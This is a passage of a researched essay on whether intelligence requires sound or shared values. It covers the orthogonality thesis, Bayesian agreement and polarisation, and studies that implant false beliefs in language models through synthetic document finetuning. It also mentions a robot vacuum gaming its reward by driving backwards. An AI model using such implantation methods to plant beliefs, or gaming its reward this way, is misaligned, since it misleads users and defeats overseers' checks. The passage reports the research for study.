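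Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose the paperclip system wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. He describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the system and reads its code. The captor offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the system changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the system refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The system agrees and rewrites its goal, because that is how to get the most paperclips.

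The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

People do change their goals, as Müller and Cannon point out, and they don't always do it by consulting an older goal. But people who reflect can come to hold very different values. John Newton captained slave ships until 1754, and in 1788 he published an attack on the slave trade. John C. Calhoun, one of the ablest American politicians of his time, was also capable of reflecting on his values. He thought about slavery for much of his career and told the Senate in 1837 that it was "a positive good".

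Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture every possible goal as a point on a map, and a system's reflection as a path across it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, every path ends at the same point. There might instead be a few endpoints, with the system's starting point determining which one it reached, or some paths might never end. Müller and Cannon's argument implies that a general intelligence can move around the map, but it doesn't establish which of these possibilities is correct.

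Müller and Cannon consider defending the orthogonality thesis by claiming that any goal is as good as any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They reply that anyone who relies on this assumption should state and defend it. That is fair, but even if there are no moral facts, a system can notice that two of its goals conflict or that one rests on a mistake.

A system that could not consider whether winning at Go was worthwhile would lack a kind of thought available to most adults. It is therefore reasonable to require the ability to reflect on goals, as Geudens does with his "normative generality". But this requirement concerns what a system can think about, and Calhoun met it.

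### How intelligence evolved

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence cannot work without values because there are too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to examine 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves to cover them all. The real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. An agent that began by building a complete, neutral model of its situation would never act, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem.

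Animals avoid the problem because natural selection has made some things matter to them. An animal that dislikes bitterness can spit out a bitter, poisonous berry without calculating the effects of eating it. Heylighen thinks that values direct attention in the same way throughout human thinking, and concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

Heylighen thinks language models solve the frame problem by learning values from human text. Asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly write something like "morally wrong", because that is how people usually finish it. He argues that a model asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production will discuss machinery and materials, and will never suggest using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

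This explains well why a chatbot's ordinary answers are usually decent, but Heylighen goes too far in saying that the probability of the gruesome suggestion is zero. People also write horror stories, and a model trained on them can continue one. Heylighen himself warns that a model may help a criminal, or take unethical steps on behalf of an honest user, unless its makers train it not to. What he calls values are also much broader than morality. He defines them as systematic preferences, and a chess program's preference for keeping its queen is enough to rule out many bad moves. A strong sense of what is relevant doesn't require morality either, since a burglar needs one too.

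Heylighen's account of evolution gives little reason to expect evolution to produce sound values. He says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and that it gave people the instinct for dominance behind so many wars and coups. If human intelligence is full of values, selfishness and dominance are among them. He also denies that AI systems have inherent values. He says they have only "acquired preferences" and get their goals from users. Yet he credits them with "remarkable intelligence", so he can't think that intelligence requires a system to care about anything on its own account.

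The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also doubts that intelligence can be separated from the rest of a mind. In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she criticises the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals or values of its own until people insert them. "Nothing in the current science of psychology or neuroscience supports this possibility," she writes. In humans, at least, intelligence is closely connected to our goals, our sense of self, and our social and cultural surroundings. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through an upbringing of its own.

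Her evidence comes from people and other animals, so it may not apply to machines. Traits that always occur together in animals can occur separately in a machine. For example, every animal that can count also gets hungry, but a pocket calculator doesn't. In a passage quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Bostrom argues that an intelligent social species might well care about loyalty, cheating and reputation, but that an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, where two imaginary birds discuss other minds. One bird thinks friendship could arise in quite a few evolved species, but she is less hopeful about a machine, because building one is so different from evolution.

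*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI often treat an argument that something is possible as evidence that it is likely. This is a fair criticism of some predictions about hostile machines, and Mitchell may be right about how the first general intelligences will develop. But how our own minds developed can't show that good values are part of intelligence.

*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account of a public debate, reports that Mitchell also made an argument about common sense. She said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean by an incomplete instruction, and that a machine that burned all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task wouldn't deserve to be called intelligent.

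Mitchell describes a small-scale example in her Quanta column. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a program that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper. The robot learned to drive backwards. It had no idea what he wanted, and Mitchell is right to count that against its intelligence. But a much cleverer robot might know exactly what he wanted and still drive backwards, because its reward depended only on the bumper. It would be like a lawyer who understands the purpose of a tax law and finds a way around it. Mitchell's argument supports requiring a system to understand our values, which the lawyer and the amoralist can do without sharing them.

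### Communities that count goodness as intelligence

Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, thinks the usual tests of machine intelligence leave out morality. He points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, never decided that Go was worth playing. In City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*, he proposes something like a "Mencian test", named after the fourth-century BC Confucian philosopher Mencius. It would test for compassion and responsiveness to others as well as skill with language and abstract reasoning.

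Mencius thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and not out of a desire for the parents' gratitude or a good reputation. He treated this feeling as the beginning of benevolence, and a sense of right and wrong as the beginning of wisdom. For him, someone with no sense of right and wrong was not fully wise, even if he was very skilled at something like Go.

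It is hard to see how anyone could run the test, because Mencius cared about the motive and a single rescue doesn't reveal it. A swindler who pulled the child out to win the parents' trust would look just like a kind man. Bai himself asks whether a machine that recognised suffering and gave the perfect compassionate reply would have moral intelligence or only simulate it.

Some communities' everyday words also link intelligence with goodness. In a 2001 study, Elena Grigorenko, Robert Sternberg and colleagues found that Luo people in rural Kenya used four main words for intelligence: *rieko* (mostly knowledge and skill), *luoro* (respect), *winjo* (understanding how to handle real-life problems) and *paro* (initiative). When people rated children on these qualities, only the ratings for *rieko* correlated with the children's scores on Western-style ability tests and their school marks in English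 and mathematics.

The psychologist Robert Serpell found something similar among the Chewa of eastern Zambia. He asked adults which village children they would choose for a task that needed some sense, and why. Their word *nzelu* covers both cleverness and social responsibility, so a child who was quick but could not be trusted to help did not fully have *nzelu*.

These studies count against the view that morality has nothing to do with intelligence by definition. English-speaking psychologists and engineers chose to use the word "intelligence" mainly for problem-solving, and they could have chosen differently. But a Chewa farmer and an American engineer can agree that a clever thief plans well and that nobody should trust him, and the farmer has a word for the cleverness alone. If they argue over whether the thief is "intelligent", they are arguing about how to translate *nzelu*.

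This version of the view also comes closest to requiring shared beliefs. Respect and responsibility mean different things in different places. In one village a respectful child obeys her elders without question, and in another she may politely tell them they are wrong. If local standards of good behaviour were part of intelligence, a system could be intelligent in one village but not in the other, just as the system in the original example passed with one panel and failed with the other.

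### Right but unpopular

The other versions instead require values that are correct, or that a system has reached by reasoning well, and most people may not hold such values. In about 1785, when England still hanged men for having sex with other men, Jeremy Bentham wrote but never published an essay arguing that the law should not punish them. A panel of his contemporaries looking for sound moral judgement would probably have failed him, though most people in Britain today would agree with him.

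Nobody knows which present-day opinions will look as bad in two centuries. A system that discovered the moral truth might tell us that eating meat is a terrible wrong, or that abortion is. Millions of people would take either answer as proof that the system was faulty. If it discovered the truth about capital punishment, its answer would contradict at least one of the two panels. No panel could grade the system's answers fairly without already knowing the moral truth.

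The moral truth could even be bad for all of us. Müller and Cannon think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse it. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence that acted on this view would turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by this measure, so the superintelligence would convert them too.

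Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let the system use the other hundred billion or so galaxies to produce pleasure. This depends on his view that we might be able to choose the system's values when we build it. If Häggström's Tall Order were true and utilitarianism required our galaxy as well, a sufficiently intelligent system would take it.

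## Whether able reasoners with the same evidence agree

A system with shocking views on meat or abortion might have discovered something that everyone else missed, or it might be wrong. It would be easier to tell which if evidence and ability together determined what to believe. Two able reasoners with the same evidence would then always agree, so a dissenter would have to lack some evidence or ability.

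Philosophers and statisticians often model an ideal reasoner as a Bayesian, who gives every claim a probability and revises it by Bayes' theorem. Each observation multiplies her odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that a new fertiliser increases wheat yields, and Ben gives it 0.1. They then see results from ten test plots, and each result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's odds rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1, and Ben's rise from 1:9 to about 114:1.

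| Plots seen | Ann's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.780 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.991 |

They began 80 percentage points apart and end less than one point apart, without either of them being cleverer than the other.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

If Ben had started at a probability of 0, the plots would not have persuaded him, just as the hospital reports could not persuade the system that was certain its drug was safe. He and Ann also had to agree about what each result was evidence for. In an example from *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014), two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that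 Jones is better.

Disagreement about whether to trust a source can have the same effect. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that their government will devalue the currency this month, and then the finance ministry denies it. They agree that an honest ministry would issue a denial 10% of the time if a devaluation was coming and 50% of the time if it wasn't, and that a deceitful ministry would issue one 90% of the time before a devaluation, to stop people selling the currency, and 30% of the time otherwise. Ann is 90% sure that the ministry is honest, and Ben is 90% sure that it is deceitful. Both calculate correctly, but Ann's probability of a devaluation falls to 27%, because her likelihood ratio for the denial is 0.18/0.48, while Ben's rises to 72%, because his is 0.82/0.32.

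Nielsen and Stewart state in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that evidence pushes two people further apart on a claim if and only if its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person who was less confident of the claim and above 1 for the person who was more confident.

The best-known experiment on this kind of polarisation dates from 1979. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. Afterwards the supporters were more convinced that executions deter murder, and the opponents were less convinced.

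Psychologists took this as clearly irrational, but Jern and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner could do the same. In their example, Alice, a supporter, is 80% confident that executions deter murder and 80% confident that most experts think they don't. She assumes that a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only half the time if they are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. The study against deterrence lowers her confidence from 80% to 67%, and the study in favour then raises it to 88%. Bob, an opponent with the opposite views, goes from 20% to 7% and then to 12%. Conflicting studies are evidence that research on the subject is unreliable, and so that the experts are wrong. Alice and Bob each think the experts disagree with them, so each takes the conflict as support for their own view.

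Jern and colleagues claim only that the results don't rule out that people in the experiment reasoned like this. They also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities. Where the structure of the problem allowed beliefs to move apart, they did so in about 5 to 12% of trials, so cases like Alice and Bob's are not extremely rare.

However, an ideal Bayesian could not predict such a shift. Her present confidence must equal the average of the levels she might reach later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she knew that an evening with her favourite newspaper would make her more confident, she should be more confident already. *Rational Polarization* points out that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, polarisation that people can predict must therefore be irrational, whatever their background beliefs. The paper argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, so it rejects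 those assumptions.

### Two theorems about agreement

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and the probabilities they now give to an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Priors are the probabilities people start with before getting any evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

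For example, two doctors start out 50% sure that a patient has an infection. Each runs a different test, after which one is 80% sure and the other 20% sure. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other's test must have shown without being told the result. The two results are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so both doctors go back to 50%. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write that another person's opinion provides "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

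Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to Ann and Ben, because they had different priors about the fertiliser. If two ideal reasoners know each other's opinions and still disagree, the theorem suggests that they had different priors or that one doubts the other's reasoning, not that either is less able.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if people start with different priors but agree on which events are possible, and they observe the same endless stream of events, then with probability 1 their forecasts of everything still to come will converge. The description of the first condition as agreement on which events are possible comes from *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996).

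QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, one expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. But their probabilities for some statements about the coin's long-run behaviour still differ by as much as 23 points, so full agreement takes much longer.

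The requirement to agree on what is possible is stricter than it looks. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both accept that any finite sequence of tosses could happen. But each gives no chance to the other's view of how often the coin lands heads in the long run, so no number of tosses will change either person's mind.

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require people to meet this condition, which "just assumes a great deal of agreement out of the gate". A reasoner also can't meet it by avoiding probabilities of 0. When there are infinitely many possibilities, such as all the exact values a coin's bias could take, she has to give almost all of them a probability of 0. They also point out that the theorem shows only that each person is sure, by her own probabilities, that the two will converge, not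 that they will.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

Even a very able learner cannot avoid these problems by working from the data alone, without a prior. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show why.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate these theorems with a learner who predicts each morning for three days whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad breakfasts, and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule gets all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in another three, and none right in the last. If the sequences are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average.

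Wolpert concluded that, averaged over all situations, every learning algorithm is as good as any other. On this view, choosing the method that did worst on test data is as justified as choosing the one that did best. One objection is that treating every sequence as equally likely assumes that the past carries no information about the future, which makes learning impossible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that general intelligence would then be futile, which contradicts our experience. But it acknowledges that trusting induction because it has worked so far is circular.

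Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's conclusion but accept the weaker claim that any algorithm that learns from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some patterns over others. Two able systems with different biases can reach different conclusions from the same data. If both favor simple patterns, and such patterns are common in their world, they may still agree about most things.

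### Measures that can favour any opinion

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has this kind of bias because it favours environments whose programs are short in a chosen programming language. For a system that only makes predictions, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, since a different language adds only a limited number of errors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) stresses that this number can still be enormous.

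Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent that acts has no such protection. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the measure, provided that it and the measure use the same language. They then make it obey an arbitrary rule:

1. Choose any rule that a program can follow, such as always praising the government.
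2. Choose a language with a very short program for a world that looks completely normal as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent ever breaks it, its reward is 0 for ever after. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.
3. With suitable settings, the agent starts out 99% sure that it is in this world. While it obeys the rule, everything it sees is exactly what it would see in a normal world, so its confidence never falls.
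4. Breaking the rule therefore seems worth at most about 1% of the maximum reward. The agent keeps praising the government unless it expects to get even less by doing so.

An agent that reasons perfectly can still start with the false belief that disobeying will send it to hell. Disobeying once would show it that hell was not real, but it is too afraid to try. Two agents in the same world can therefore end up with different evidence because their priors led them to act differently.

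An AIXI that uses one language can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. With the right language, any rule that a program can follow scores close to the maximum, and Leike and Hutter note that this includes doing nothing. The judges could also choose a language that gives nearly all the weight to a world that rewards their opinion of capital punishment, and any system that disagreed with them would then get a very low score.

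Leike and Hutter call the languages they used for this unnatural, and most people would agree. But nobody has found an accepted definition of a natural one, so Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective. A defender of the measure can still say it gives sensible rankings in any language an engineer would use, though that relies on the engineer's judgement.

### Whether evidence allows more than one rational belief

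Some starting points may be more rational than others, even if mathematics can't show which. In philosophy, "uniqueness" is the claim that a given body of evidence always makes exactly one attitude to a question rational. On this view, if the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 that executions deter murder, anyone with the same evidence who gives it 0.4 has made a mistake. Permissivists think the evidence sometimes allows both probabilities.

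Roger White attacked permissivism in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). He imagined someone who knows that the evidence in a trial allows her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the evidence or take a randomly chosen pill that would give her one of the two beliefs. Her belief would be rational either way, so it is hard to see why studying the evidence would be a better way to find the truth.

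Miriam Schoenfield replied in "Permission to Believe" (2014) that people have their own standards for weighing evidence. A juror who thinks her standards are likely to lead her to the truth has a good reason to use them rather than the pill, which might give her a belief that conflicts with them. White's supporters can ask why she trusts her own standards if she admits that people with other standards are just as rational.

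Uniqueness also seems to require a single correct prior, and the obvious candidate, which treats all possibilities as equally likely, gives conflicting answers. Bas van Fraassen showed this with a case like this one. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges up to one metre long, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has an edge of half a metre or less is 1/2. If every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8, because a half-metre cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-metre cube.

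Even if uniqueness is true, it doesn't help the judges much. It implies that if they and the system have the same evidence and disagree, at least one side is not fully rational, but it doesn't show which.

### Clever people and contested questions

People aren't ideal Bayesians, but studies can test whether more able people are less one-sided and agree more. "Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability" (2007), by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, reports two experiments in which 1,484 university students rated disputed factual claims that bore on their own sex, smoking, drinking or religion. The students tended to favour claims that suited them. In eight comparisons, Stanovich and West found very little evidence that students with higher cognitive ability did this less.

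In another of their experiments, 78% of American students wanted the United States to ban a German car that was unusually dangerous to people in other cars. Only 51% thought Germany should ban an American car that was just as dangerous. The gap was no smaller among students with high test scores. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed this research in 2013 and concluded that the bias has very little relation to intelligence. More able students did somewhat better in earlier studies that told them to set their opinions aside, so they may have the skill but not use it unless told to.

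Knowledge doesn't reliably lead people to agree either. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) analysed data from the General Social Survey, a nationally representative survey of American adults. The rounds they used included about 6,500 people in all, although many questions went to only some of them. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, evolution and climate change, people with more education and science literacy were more divided by politics or religion. The study found little such division over genetically modified food or nanotechnology.

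Effects like these can be small. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that concern about climate change rose slightly with scientific and numerical skill among people with egalitarian and communitarian values (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among people with hierarchical and individualist values (−0.12).

These surveys show that opinions and knowledge are correlated, but they don't explain why. Educated people may know better what their own side thinks, or they may read different things. Drummond and Fischhoff also found that people who trusted science more were more likely to accept its findings on all six topics, as one would expect if respondents, like Ann and Ben, disagreed about the source.

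In Kahan's best-known experiment, published in 2017, everyone got the same data. He and his colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a table of results for a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, the rash got better for 223 and worse for 75. Among people who didn't, it got better for 107 and worse for 21. The rash improved for 75% of users and 84% of non-users, although the raw counts make the cream seem to work. People who were good with numbers interpreted the results correctly more often. Other participants saw the same kind of table about whether crime had fallen in cities that banned concealed handguns. People with low numerical skill were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. For people with high skill, the gap was 45 points.

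This suggested that clever people use their ability to protect their opinions, but later work has weakened that conclusion. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not confirm that numerical skill increased the political bias. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between the two in a large probability sample of Americans. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand have argued that such experiments can't easily separate wanting a conclusion from having prior reasons to expect it. Someone who already has good evidence that a gun law works can reasonably check a surprising table more carefully.

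Overall, the studies give little sign that intelligence leads people to agree on contested questions, though they don't show that it increases disagreement either. Professional philosophers may be a partial exception. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, about 75% accepted or leaned towards the view that capital punishment is impermissible, and about 18% towards the view that it is permissible. Reasoning may have produced that majority, but so may the politics of the people who become philosophers, and the minority had read the same arguments.

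### Disputes that evidence can't settle

The theorems about agreement all concern probabilities. They apply to a dispute only if both sides assign probabilities to the same claim and some observation would be more likely if that claim were true than if it were false.

Of the four kinds of contested matter, the arguments for agreement apply best to empirical questions on which experts agree. For example, a great deal of shared evidence shows that human activity is warming the climate. Someone who has seen it and still disagrees must have started with an extreme prior, distrusted the sources, or reasoned badly. Dissent on such a question is therefore some evidence against a system's general intelligence.

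The theorems also apply to questions that divide experts, but the evidence on those questions is often too weak to outweigh the priors. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed three decades of research on capital punishment and murder rates, and concluded that the studies did not show whether executions increase murders, reduce them or make no difference. Two excellent reasoners with different priors could read all of that research and still disagree about the effect of executions.

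In a dispute over a word such as "racist", able reasoners should come to agree about how people use it, but not necessarily about which usage to adopt.

Aumann's theorem is even less help in resolving differences of value, because it only concerns probabilities. Suppose two ministers have the same evidence and agree that each execution has a 50% chance of preventing one murder and a 1% chance of killing an innocent person. One thinks executing an innocent person is 10 times as bad as failing to prevent a murder. If preventing a murder counts as 1, she puts the expected benefit at 0.5 and the expected harm at 0.1, so she supports the death penalty. Her colleague thinks it is 100 times as bad, so he puts the expected harm at 1 and opposes the death penalty.

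If there are moral facts, the ministers might also give different probabilities to a moral claim, such as that murderers deserve to die. But murder rates and court records would be the same whether or not the claim was true, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't change anyone's probability. A moral realist could treat our intuitions about justice as evidence, but Kant and Beccaria would then disagree about whose intuitions to trust, much as Ann and Ben disagreed about the ministry.

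## Whether a model's beliefs can be changed without changing its abilities

Surveys can show which opinions tend to go with ability, but not how changing one of a person's opinions would affect her ability. Nobody can reverse a person's view of a gun law, leave the rest of her mind alone and test her again. Engineers can do something close to this with a language model. They train a copy to hold a different belief, then give the copy and the original the same tests. If the copy holds the new belief and scores the same as the original, the model didn't need the old belief to do well on those tests.

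### Writing a false fact into a model

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe a way to do this that they developed mainly at Anthropic. A model gets its picture of the world from text, so they give it text from an imaginary world:

1. They start with a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood is true. In one such world, the right temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is really about 350°F.
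2. A language model works out which kinds of document would mention the fact, such as textbooks or news articles, and thinks of ideas for individual documents.
3. It writes the documents and then revises each one to make it more realistic and consistent with the description.
4. The researchers train the target model to predict the words of about 40,000 of these documents, much as it learned from real text in the first place.

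Most of the experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and the researchers repeated many of them on other models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the falsehoods were invented news, such as a claim that a Delaware judge had upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package, when she had struck it down. Others were what the researchers call egregious, such as a claim that the answer to a sum depends on where you are. The models came to accept a wide range of falsehoods but not the most egregious.

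Some falsehoods are harder to implant because they conflict with more of what a model knows. One set of documents described a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong instead of a quarter. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so under that law the Earth's pull on it would be 60 times weaker than it really is. A month would then last √60 times as long, or about seven months. A model that accepts this law has to revise what it knows about the calendar or explain the conflict away. By contrast, a false claim about a judge's ruling on a pay package conflicts with little else the model knows.

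After this training, Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but when shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one.

### How deep the falsehoods go

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models believe such falsehoods or only repeat them. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared results across four levels of plausibility.

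| Kind of falsehood | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News from after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold and looked like real knowledge inside the model |
| News from before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and in three of five cases looked like real knowledge |
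| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survived challenges but looked different from real knowledge |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used less consistently and often abandoned under scrutiny |

Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the model used the falsehood when nobody had mentioned it. They asked a model with the false belief about cakes to write code for a smart oven, and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. The models generally acted on the falsehoods they had learned, except for the egregious ones. Making the documents more diverse, while keeping their number at 40,000, hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it use the falsehood much more in other tasks.

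The researchers then tested whether the beliefs would hold up when challenged. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue with it for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Most beliefs survived, and some models tried to persuade their opponent. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more time to think made almost no difference. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still answered 450°F.

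Finally, the researchers examined the model's internal activity with a linear probe. A probe multiplies each number in that activity, x₁, x₂ and so on, by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that true statements get positive scores and false ones get negative scores. When the researchers trained probes only on ordinary facts, the probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. They then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to find any difference between the two groups that held across subjects. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods the probes identified, because a probe may detect some quirk of the artificial documents.

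Putting the same falsehoods in a model's standing instructions had a shallower effect. The model used them in many tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. A model told to state a claim can therefore appear to believe it until someone argues against it.

Training can also teach a model to pretend to believe something. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend a false claim was true, and the model stopped acting as if it believed the claim once they removed the instruction. But a notice at the top of each document saying that the claim was false did little to stop the model from believing it, unless the claim was egregiously false.

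Some beliefs depend on the name the model is given. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, the model was trained on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim although the claim is false. It then acted as if it believed the claim only when its instructions gave its name as Qwen3, which makes it hard to say what the model itself believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs.

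### What happened to the models' abilities

Before and after training, Wang and colleagues gave their models standard tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science, school mathematics, following instructions and safety. They found that training had only an "insubstantial" effect on the scores of Haiku and Llama. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much worse after training, but they think the most likely cause was the training method. OpenAI's system only let them train the model on replies in a conversation, so they had to present each document as a reply.

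A chemistry test bears more directly on whether learning a falsehood damages related knowledge. Wang and colleagues taught copies of Haiku false information about making dangerous substances, including ricin and methamphetamine. The copies' scores on college chemistry questions did not fall.

However, a standard test can easily miss damage to one narrow subject. MMLU, the general knowledge test they used, has about 14,000 questions. If a false belief about baking made a model get 20 more of them wrong, its score would fall by only 0.14 percentage points, too little to notice, even though the model would give bakers the wrong oven temperatures. The results therefore show that a model can have a false belief and keep its general ability, but not that the belief does no harm.

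*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests how learning a false fact affects a model's other beliefs. If documents convince a model that astronomers found a new planet in 2025, for instance, it should also expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026. In a model with 3 billion weights, related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but unrelated ones changed too. A model with 8 billion weights mostly kept its unrelated beliefs, though its related ones did not always change much. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, a falsehood would do less damage to a larger model's other beliefs.

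Training on one subject can also make a model bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, had done very well in trials. When they asked it what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned the drug. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced the problem, as did starting each document with a special tag, which the model learned to associate with the subject.

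These experiments mostly used models that are now far behind the most capable ones. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed the falsehoods at least as firmly as smaller ones, and GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried, was among the easiest to convince. They note that future models may get better at questioning their own beliefs. They also implanted isolated facts, which are much narrower than a political ideology or a moral outlook.

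### Retraining DeepSeek and instructing Grok

Companies have made larger changes to models' political answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that repeated official positions or refused to answer when asked about subjects the Chinese government censors. The following month Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version called R1 1776.

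According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 questions, in several languages, that had led to censored answers. It then trained R1 on factual answers to those questions. The company has not revealed exactly where it got the factual answers.

*R1 1776*, Perplexity's description of the model, reports tests on more than 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects. People and AI judges checked how often the model dodged a question or gave a sanitised answer. Perplexity also compared the two versions on reasoning and found them "on par". *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* lists the four tests used, which were MMLU, a reading test (DROP), and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2024).

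If Perplexity's results are right, R1 didn't need its old political answers to reason well. But the company was testing its own product, and its political test measured evasion rather than accuracy. A model could stop avoiding questions about Taiwan and start giving equally one-sided answers from an American point of view.

It is also unclear how much the model's beliefs changed. R1 may already have contained accurate information about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the retraining may only have made it output that information. The retraining probably made R1 more useful in one way, because the old political training had interfered with its answer to a business question. In an example from eWeek, the original model answered a question about Taiwan and Nvidia's prospects by defending China's claim to the island. The retrained version gave a financial analysis that included the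 risk of Chinese retaliation.

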